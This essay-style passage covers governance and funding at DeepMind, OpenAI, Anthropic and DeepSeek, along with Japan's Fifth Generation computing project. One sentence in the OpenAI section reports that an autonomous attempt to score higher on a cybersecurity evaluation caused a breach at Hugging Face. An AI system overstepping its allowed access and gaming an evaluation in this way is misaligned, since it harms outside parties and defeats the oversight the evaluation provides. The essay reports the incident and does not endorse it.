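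The softer promises have not lasted either. In 2016 DeepMind set up a panel of independent reviewers for its work with British hospitals and assured patients that their data would never be linked to Google's products. Two years later Google took over the health team and the panel ended, though Google said the hospitals would keep control of the data. Google's AI principles, published in 2018, ruled out work on weapons. Google removed that pledge in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI.

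An independent DeepMind would not necessarily have been a better host. Under the founders' plan, a board they had helped design would have held enormous power, and voters would have had no more say over it than they have over Alphabet's directors. It is also unclear who would have paid the laboratory's bills, which ran into the billions. It might have needed another large company's backing, on whatever terms that company set. The failed bid for independence is good evidence that an owner will not give up control of a valuable AI laboratory when asked, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the owner did.

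Since then DeepMind has become steadily less separate from Google. The 2023 merger turned it from a research laboratory into the maker of Google's main product. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations without the chief executive title and answers directly to Pichai.

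Jeff Dean, who had helped start Google Brain fifteen years earlier, announced his departure at the same time. He left with three other veteran Google researchers to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Dean told the *New York Times* that a team outside a public company can more freely make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power.

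## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies designed to limit the profit motive

DeepMind's founders tried to limit the buyer's power only after selling their laboratory. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set limits on investors' power at the outset, when investors still had little to lose. OpenAI has since rewritten its limits twice to raise more money. Anthropic kept most of its limits and sold shares to the public in November 2026.

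### OpenAI's changes of form

OpenAI began partly as a response to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing advanced AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December they and several others, including Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, launched OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledged funding. Their announcement said that a laboratory with no need to earn a financial return could concentrate on what was best for humanity.

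OpenAI received much less than that. Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and OpenAI has said that other donors gave more than $90 million. Together, these gifts would roughly pay for one training run of 10^26 operations today. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, its leaders realised in 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they could hope to raise in donations. Musk agreed that they needed a for-profit company but wanted majority ownership and control of it. The others refused, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

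In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit, explaining that it would have to spend billions on computing and attracting staff. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Any profit above the caps belonged to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

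The board used its control on 17 November 2023, when four directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do this, and their duty was to the mission, not to investors. The *New York Times* reported that when executives warned that the company might collapse, the director Helen Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

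A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a concern about safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore leaves open whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model. But it shows that legal control gives a board little power if the staff can leave together and a company with plenty of chips will hire them.

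Investors prompted the next change. In late 2024 OpenAI argued that people investing such large sums wanted ordinary shares, without caps on their returns. Some had made restructuring a condition of their funding. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI first proposed that the non-profit give up all control. It dropped that proposal in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.

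OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of it, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Each later sale of new shares dilutes these holdings. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time, however many shares it owns. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release, and on safety and security matters the directors must consider only the mission.

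These powers are considerable, but at the closing all the foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. With almost the same members, the foundation's board is unlikely to discover mistakes made by the company's directors.

The foundation also gave up its claim to everything above the caps. In a hypothetical example where the caps total $1 trillion and the company eventually pays out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the 2019 rules, but a 26% holding would bring in $1.3 trillion. If the company paid out only $500 billion, the non-profit could have received nothing under the old rules, but would receive $130 billion from the 26% holding. The foundation also has a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would somewhat reduce the shortfall in the first case.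 The new terms are better for the foundation if the company is moderately successful, but could leave it with far less if AI transforms the economy.

### The lawsuit and the postponed listing

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves at a charity's expense. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had missed the three-year time limit for suing, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure (Fortune, 2026) or whether Microsoft had aided a breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

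The verdict therefore leaves OpenAI's structure in place without settling whether the founders were entitled to change it. The two attorneys general, who negotiated with OpenAI mostly in private, are the only outsiders who have altered the outcome so far.

OpenAI has not yet gone public. In September 2026 it ruled out a listing that year, for safety reasons according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Altman said the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By December OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027. It had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had hoped (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027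 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). It had raised about $11 billion of the $20 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). Altman's worries about safety may be sincere, but the delay is weak evidence of restraint, because a company that struggles to find private buyers also has a financial reason to put off a public sale.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

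Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. They made it a public benefit corporation with the stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must also weigh the interests of people the company materially affects.

In practice, this duty mainly protects directors who already want to spend money on safety and does little to force others to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. Members of the public harmed by an AI system cannot sue on these grounds. A company can also give up the status, as CNBC later reported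 Musk's xAI had done by May 2024.

Anthropic's founders wanted something stronger and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. They would deal with extreme events and long-range matters, such as whether managers had good reasons to check future models for catastrophic risks rather than rush them to market.

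The stock-market listing added a second centre of control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October, divides the common stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
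| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F consists of a single share, which outweighs all other shares combined in a general vote. The trust chooses most of the board. Shareholders elect the remaining directors in a general vote, so the founders can use the Class F share to choose them, even if every public shareholder objects.

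Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic sold them at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026) and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any share listing in history (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Google had refused DeepMind a much milder arrangement, but Google already owned DeepMind outright, whereas Anthropic's founders still controlled their company and were selling parts of it to investors who could accept the terms or decline to buy.

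The design protects Anthropic well against its investors. Nobody can take it over by buying shares, and no activist fund can vote out managers for delaying a product. Business partners cannot gain votes by investing either. In March 2025 the *New York Times* reported, citing court papers, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and had no voting rights. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing control. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that their control ends if the founders' company has fewer than three of them for 90 days.

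The trust offers much less protection against the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get Altman back, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff would have a legal route to a similar result. That could be a sensible precaution against foolish trustees, but it also means the trust is weakest in the kind of dispute that defeated OpenAI's board, where a popular chief executive disagrees with the people meant to supervise the company. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If that is right, the trustees may not recognise a dangerous technical decision in time.

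The design does not remove the need for money. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in the filing, and Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing and raised about $79 billion more, before fees, from the shares it sold itself. Together, these sums cover about a quarter of those commitments. Most of the rest will have to come from customers, who can influence what Anthropic builds even without voting rights.

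A share structure also cannot protect a company from its government, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and proposals for public stakes in AI companies show.

### How much restraint the designs have produced

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the shares were due to begin trading, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He announced this in a sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment between the model's behavior and its developers' intentions. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym,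 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's modelling, reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because research continues during the pause. Staff can keep testing ideas and improving algorithms, so the training run starts with better methods and makes up most of the lost time.

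Amodei also promised, probably more importantly, that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. The delays are short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer almost unspeakably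 inadequate and wants companies to stop altogether.

These estimates measure the effect on the world, which is not quite the same as how much revenue a company would give up for caution. A six-week delay to a flagship product could lose Anthropic customers even if it barely slows the field. Yet Michael Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, wrote that the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's prices are weak evidence, and investors may have concluded that the delay would cost the company little. Still, the founders did not need their special voting rights to protect the delay from angry shareholders, so that part of the design remains untested.

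It also matters that Anthropic delayed alone. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development unless the whole industry did, and the delay went somewhat further than that. But in Mowshowitz's reading of the same filing, Anthropic makes "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei wants the law to impose a speed limit on that process. A company can consistently want a rule for everyone and still race until the rule exists, but its voluntary limits will then tend to stay small.

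OpenAI has also paused, but only after a breach, which is a lower standard than pausing before one. An autonomous attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation led to a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to stop its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

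On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company's claim that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

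Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policies allowed. A company does need to protect secrets, even from people with good motives, but OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. Outside evaluation also depends on employees feeling free to answer evaluators' questions. Even if the dismissals were fair, they probably made such evaluation harder, at least until OpenAI explains what staff may tell METR.

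Neither company's design does much to reduce pressure from competitors. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company not to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma. A company gains by racing ahead if its rival slows down, and loses ground by slowing down if its rival races, so each races, although both might prefer that neither did. A trust can replace directors who care too much about profit, but even directors who care only about safety would face the same choice if they believed that losing the lead to a careless rival was worse than hurrying.

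The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step and that the industry needs predictable pacing that others can verify.

### Whether compute left the founders a choice

At the Musk trial, OpenAI's lawyers defended the restructuring as necessary to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race (The Decoder, 2026). There is some evidence for this. DeepMind sold itself to Google, OpenAI put a company inside a charity, and Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, set up a company from the beginning. The cost of chips probably helps explain why three groups with unusual ideals all ended up selling AI.

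But in 2019 the bills were still small. Outside estimates put the final training run of GPT-3, in 2020, at only a few million dollars. OpenAI needed billions because it planned to make its models much larger, and its own research explained why that would work. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's error falls smoothly as compute increases:

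error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so each further 11% reduction takes ten times as much compute as the last. A laboratory that wants steady improvement from this source alone must keep multiplying its budget. Kaplan and McCandlish went on to help found Anthropic. The release of ChatGPT later led Google to speed up its own AI work. The high cost of staying at the frontier is partly a result of what these founders did, though Google had the chips and researchers to discover the relationship between compute and error, and someone probably would have done so before long.

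OpenAI and Anthropic had other options. The Allen Institute for AI has remained a non-profit and publishes capable models without trying to build the most advanced ones. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. OpenAI's leaders have never invoked this promise. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised about $3 billion by the following spring without a product to sell. That is a large sum for a research institute, but it would cover only about four weeks of compute at Anthropic's recent rate of spending.

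Amodei justifies working at the frontier by arguing that a careful company can improve the others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this the "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, since the laboratories compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. However, the evidence comes from the head of the company that it presents favorably, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's wanted a safer company than the ones they saw. Both attempts to make the race safer added another fast-moving competitor.

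The cost of compute forces a laboratory to become commercial if it insists on leading and no government or donor will pay. Other founders could avoid this by choosing to stay behind the frontier, but they would then have little direct control over how the most capable systems turn out, and that control is what OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders most wanted. Staying behind the frontier was also a much easier choice in 2019 than it is now. Anthropic has roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, so it could not step back without finding another way to pay for chips it has already promised to use.

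## Japan's Fifth Generation project: a state chooses the technical path

OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders turned to investors because no government was offering to pay for the AI they wanted to build. Japan's government, by contrast, began funding an AI project in 1982. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had helped Japanese firms dominate the market for memory chips, and it hoped to repeat that success in computers, where the American company IBM led. According to Hewitt's *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), MITI also wanted to answer the complaint that Japan only copied American technology. It therefore made the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project a ten-year programme of original research, and it chose the technical method with its advisers before the work began.

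The planning took three years and more than a hundred committee meetings. According to a membership list from JIPDEC, the centre that ran the study for MITI, the main committee included professors, government scientists, electronics executives and a manager from Fuji Bank. Its chairman, Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo, wrote that the machines' intelligence would be "greatly improved to match that of a human being" (quoted in Gaines, 1984, *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*). The committee's formal target was more modest. It wanted a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000.

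### Computing by proof

In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by proving things from them. Here is a complete program in Prolog, the best-known logic language:

```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yui).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines state that Hana is a parent of Ken and that Ken is a parent of Yui. The third is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If someone asks for Hana's grandchild, the computer searches for the answer without the programmer having to spell out the steps. It matches the question to the rule, which leaves two smaller questions, then matches those to the facts that Hana's child is Ken and Ken's child is Yui. Each match is one logical inference, so this answer takes three.

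MITI's planners thought logic programming could connect AI with parallel hardware. Experts would write their knowledge as rules, and many processors would work on different parts of a question at once. Kazunori Ueda, who designed the project's main language, later called logic programming the project's "central working hypothesis" (Ueda, *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, 2018).

### The institute and its machines

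The work took place in Tokyo at the new Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which had most of its researchers on loan from companies. Of its 42 researchers in April 1984, 35 came from eight companies, four from the national telephone company and three from MITI, according to the magazine *Creative Computing* (1984). By 1991 ICOT had 90 members, and another 500 people worked on the project at contractors (Uchida, *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, 1994).

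MITI covered the budget. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, gives the figures from an overview by Koichi Furukawa, one of ICOT's research leaders:

| Fiscal years | Budget | Purpose | Main machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | ¥8 billion | Basic technologies | PSI, a workstation for an extended Prolog |
| 1985–88 | ¥22 billion | Small and medium subsystems | Multi-PSI, which linked PSI processors |
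| 1989–92 | ¥24.6 billion | Complete prototype | PIM, a parallel inference machine in five designs |

The final stage took four years instead of the planned three. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the project's total cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million.

ICOT met most of its engineering targets. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) gives a speed of 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range. ICOT built about a thousand processors, though it spread them over several machines. It also wrote an entire operating system in its own logic language. Its theorem prover solved an open problem in mathematics in three hours on 256 processors. Stickel, an American researcher who had spent nine months at the institute, writes in *Report on ICOT* (1992) that one processor would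 have needed a month.

The applications were much less successful, and nothing ICOT built came close to human intelligence. ICOT built a system that predicted possible judgments in criminal cases and others that compared protein sequences, but Feigenbaum and Shrobe report that these remained demonstrations. A committee that MITI set up to assess the project rated the results highly as research but judged that companies would not be able to sell them within a few years.

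### How the project went wrong

The hardware was the most visible problem. ICOT designed special processors for logic programs because ordinary ones ran them slowly. Stickel explained why specialised processors rarely keep such a speed advantage. To use invented numbers, if designing a processor costs $50 million, a company that sells five million of them recovers the cost with $10 from each, while an institute that builds a thousand must spend $50,000 on each. The company can then put its sales revenue into successive designs until its ordinary chip is competitive even at the specialised chip's own task.

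ICOT's figures show how quickly ordinary computers caught up with its own processors. After the main project ended, ICOT rewrote its software for ordinary computers. In November 1993 it released a version that made 2 million inferences a second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on a machine from Digital Equipment. The forecasts in Kahaner's summary, from earlier that year, imply about 200,000 a second for each processor in ICOT's parallel machines, rising to about 2 million by 2000. A commercial workstation had therefore already reached the speed that ICOT expected of its own processors seven years later. Part of the workstation's speed came from a better compiler, and the tests may not be strictly comparable, but its tenfold lead over ICOT's existing processors is large enough to allow for both.

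The method also had trouble with the tasks MITI had promised. When Prolog has a choice of rules, it tries one, and if that leads nowhere it goes back and tries another. Going back is easy on one processor, but when hundreds are running, others may already have acted on the abandoned result. ICOT therefore switched to a kind of logic language that commits to the first rule whose opening test succeeds and never goes back to try another, a shift that *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes. The new language, KL1, ran well in parallel but lacked the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for reasoning. For some theorems, ICOT's programmers had to write the general matching procedure by hand in KL1, which Stickel described as a serious slowdown.

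Adding processors could not make the search for proofs practical either. If every step in a proof offers ten options, each step multiplies the possible paths by ten. A thousand processors make the search at most a thousand times faster, so they can search only three steps deeper in the same time. Gallaire, who had directed a similar European laboratory, warned in *Report on FGCS Project* (1992) that parallelism could not solve every difficult problem.

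People also had to write the rules these systems used, whereas today's models learn from examples. Even criminal law, which is already written down, was laborious to translate into logic, and Uchida wrote in 1994 that the legal reasoning system's ultimate goal was still very far away. The everyday knowledge that people use to follow a conversation or recognise a chair is even harder to turn into rules, because nobody can state most of it.

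### Whether the state locked in the wrong path

Critics of state-led technology often cite the Fifth Generation. They argue that a ministry must commit to a method early to win a budget, and that the choice then becomes policy. By that point, they say, officials have defended the method to the treasury, firms have assigned staff to it, and it has no customers who could reject it.

MITI's planners made a logic language the interface between hardware and software, so every machine and program depended on that decision. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the planning the most valuable part of the effort because it built a consensus among leading experts and passed it on to industry. But a consensus can spread a mistake just as efficiently, and users might have exposed this one sooner. Ehud Shapiro, whose work on parallel logic languages influenced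 ICOT's, complained in his *Report* (1992) that the institute developed its applications in an artificial setting, away from people who needed them.

However, ICOT was more flexible than the simple version of the argument allows. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* explains that its managers planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, and that budgets depended on results. They replaced the main language partway through. They also dropped some less central topics, and Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report*, thought they had good reasons for doing so. But they did not revisit the part of the plan that most needed it, the combination of logic programming and special processors, until the eleventh year.

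The officials were not clearly more stubborn than the researchers. At the evaluation workshop in June 1992, Shapiro watched a "Logic Programming Mafia" of researchers stand up one after another to urge two MITI officials to extend the institute's life. MITI was not completely locked in to the project: it agreed to a small two-year follow-on, but cut the budget from ¥7.2 billion in 1991 to ¥1.3 billion in 1993 and scheduled ICOT's closure for March 1995.

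The commitment also covered only a small part of Japanese computing. At its peak, the project cost about a third of 1% of what the country's electronics and communications industry spent on research and development. Companies kept making ordinary computers, and some profited from simpler AI. Sekisui, for example, estimated that it saved about $8 million a year with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, according to Stanford University News Service. A state that controlled most of a country's AI chips and researchers could do far more damage by making the same mistake.

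### The case for the project

Supporters reply that the project was partly science and partly education, and that critics judge it as if it were a product. Japanese engineers then seldom changed employers or worked with people from rival firms. ICOT put them in one building and encouraged them to publish. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) saw several researchers move between companies or into universities, and thought ICOT had produced unusually many doctorates. Uchida counted about 30 project researchers who joined major universities between 1991 and 1993. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997) found that lending staff to a temporary institute was an effective way around Japan's rigid labour market and that the knowledge spread well. However, they doubted that the project could be a model for others.

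ICOT also gave its software away, which most AI companies today do not do. By late 1994 some 2,100 people had copied about 12,000 files, a small audience for eleven years of work. For the first year or so, anyone who wanted to run the larger programs needed one of ICOT's own machines.

Many of the favourable reviews came from people close to the work. Stickel and Tick had both been researchers at ICOT, and Shapiro had a stake in its choice of language. Michard (1992), who came from outside the field, admired the engineering in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* but thought that others had built similar applications on ordinary computers. The defence of the project is convincing on the training of researchers but much weaker on the hardware, since Japan could have trained the same people without designing its own processors. Tick came close to saying so, recommending a permanent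 computer science institute free of pressure to produce advanced technology on a deadline.

### America's broader bet

The Japanese announcement alarmed the American government, which started its own programme, Strategic Computing, in 1983. The defence research agency DARPA ran it and spent about $1 billion over ten years. By 1985 it had 92 projects at 60 institutions, half of them companies and the rest universities and government laboratories. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes the programme's goal as a machine that would see, hear, speak and think like a human.

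DARPA missed that goal too, but its attempt produced more useful results, including early self-driving vehicles and a logistics planner that the American military used in the 1991 Gulf War. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer one of those vehicles, Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab. His work was much closer to modern AI than anything in ICOT's plan, and a programme with a single approved method would probably have excluded it.

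Strategic Computing could also change course more easily, which did not always help. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut AI funding severely because he did not believe AI was the next wave. He was right about the near future, but cutting so readily could have ended research that needed another twenty years.

Private companies made ICOT's hardware mistake as well. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Incorporated sold workstations built for Lisp, then the main language of American AI research. General-purpose computers overtook them, and both companies went bankrupt. Thinking Machines, founded in 1983, built computers with up to 65,536 simple processors. It had moved to ordinary Sun-type processors by the early 1990s, a little before ICOT did, and still failed in 1994. (It was not a purely private venture, since DARPA was an important backer.)

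Experts in companies and universities made the same central error, so state direction did not cause it. Better management could not have delivered human-like AI in the 1980s either. Even if each inference is counted as 100 basic operations, ICOT's fastest machine would have needed about 200 million years for the 10^26-operation training run priced earlier. The market's advantage was that Sun and Intel were already pursuing the alternative, so computing did not depend on anyone at Symbolics admitting a mistake. A government can get some of the same protection by funding rival methods, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium and plutonium.

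### What carries over to AI today

A government starting a frontier programme now would face much less technical uncertainty than MITI did. It could begin with the transformer and a published record of how performance improves with compute, whereas MITI bet on a method that had never produced anything like the promised result. Specialised chips such as Google's TPUs are also a safer choice now, because the economics Stickel described favour chips with a mass market, which AI chips now have.

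A fixed plan is still risky. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of AI's recent progress, so a public programme that committed a ten-year budget to today's design could meet every milestone and still fall behind, much as ICOT did. To avoid this, it would need outside users early on and managers with the authority to abandon its own hardware.

ICOT is weak evidence of how well a state would spend frontier-scale money. Its whole budget would cover about ten days of OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025, or about three weeks if adjusted for inflation. Its staffing would also be hard to copy. Japanese companies could lend young engineers for a few years at little risk, but a frontier AI company has strong reasons to keep its best researchers away from a rival institution. A government can avoid that problem by leaving researchers at their companies and steering the companies, as China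 now mostly does.

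## DeepSeek and the Chinese state

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI laboratory best known abroad, took no outside money for its first three years. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it with money from High-Flyer, his Hangzhou hedge fund, which trades shares using computer models. State investors first bought shares in DeepSeek in 2026 and still own little of the company. But the Chinese government can influence an AI company without owning shares in it, and was doing so long before it invested in DeepSeek.

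### A laboratory paid for by a hedge fund

By 2021 High-Flyer had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which it had bought for its trading research. The American government restricted sales of the A100 to China a year later. DeepSeek launched in 2023 (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*), and High-Flyer funded it entirely from its own balance sheet until 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

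The chips DeepSeek could buy legally were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the shortage partly with a "mixture of experts", a network that contains many small sub-networks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word). Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

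6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth the size of the 10^26-operation run priced earlier. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Many newspapers took this for the full cost of the model, although DeepSeek's technical report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and made its weights free to download. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on several mathematics and coding tests. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day because investors doubted that AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

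*冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026) cites figures from the technology publication The Information showing that DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025 and 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026. The 2025 figure is about 1% of what OpenAI reportedly paid for cloud computing that year, though DeepSeek also had older chips to use. DeepSeek's revenue for the same seven months of 2026 was 475 million yuan. A successful hedge fund could fairly comfortably fund spending at the 2025 level, but very few could sustain it at the 2026 level.

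### What Liang and his investors agreed

Press reports on DeepSeek's first outside funding round changed almost weekly. According to Fortune, the reported valuation rose from $10 billion in mid-April 2026 to $45–50 billion by 6 May. Fortune named the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, as the lead investor. The Big Fund is the state's main fund for financing chipmakers, so DeepSeek would have looked like a state project if it had led the round.

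*How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang was the largest backer in the deal that closed in June, with about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan. The technology company Tencent put in about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its associates about 5 billion. The state investor was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, with about 980 million yuan, or 2% of the round. Its starting capital came from the Big Fund's third phase, which may explain why early reports named the wrong fund.

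Liang gave up almost no control of DeepSeek. According to 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉* (2026), every outside investor except the national AI fund had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. These investors have no votes in DeepSeek, though they receive financial information early and have priority in later funding rounds. They also cannot sell their stakes for five years, according to 黄.

DeepSeek had to disclose its ownership in August, when it bought shares in the robot maker Unitree. Liang held 31.01% of DeepSeek directly and controlled another 68.71% through two partnerships, for a total of 99.72%. The remaining 0.28% is probably the national AI fund's direct holding, since 980 million yuan would buy almost exactly that share at a valuation of 350 billion yuan.

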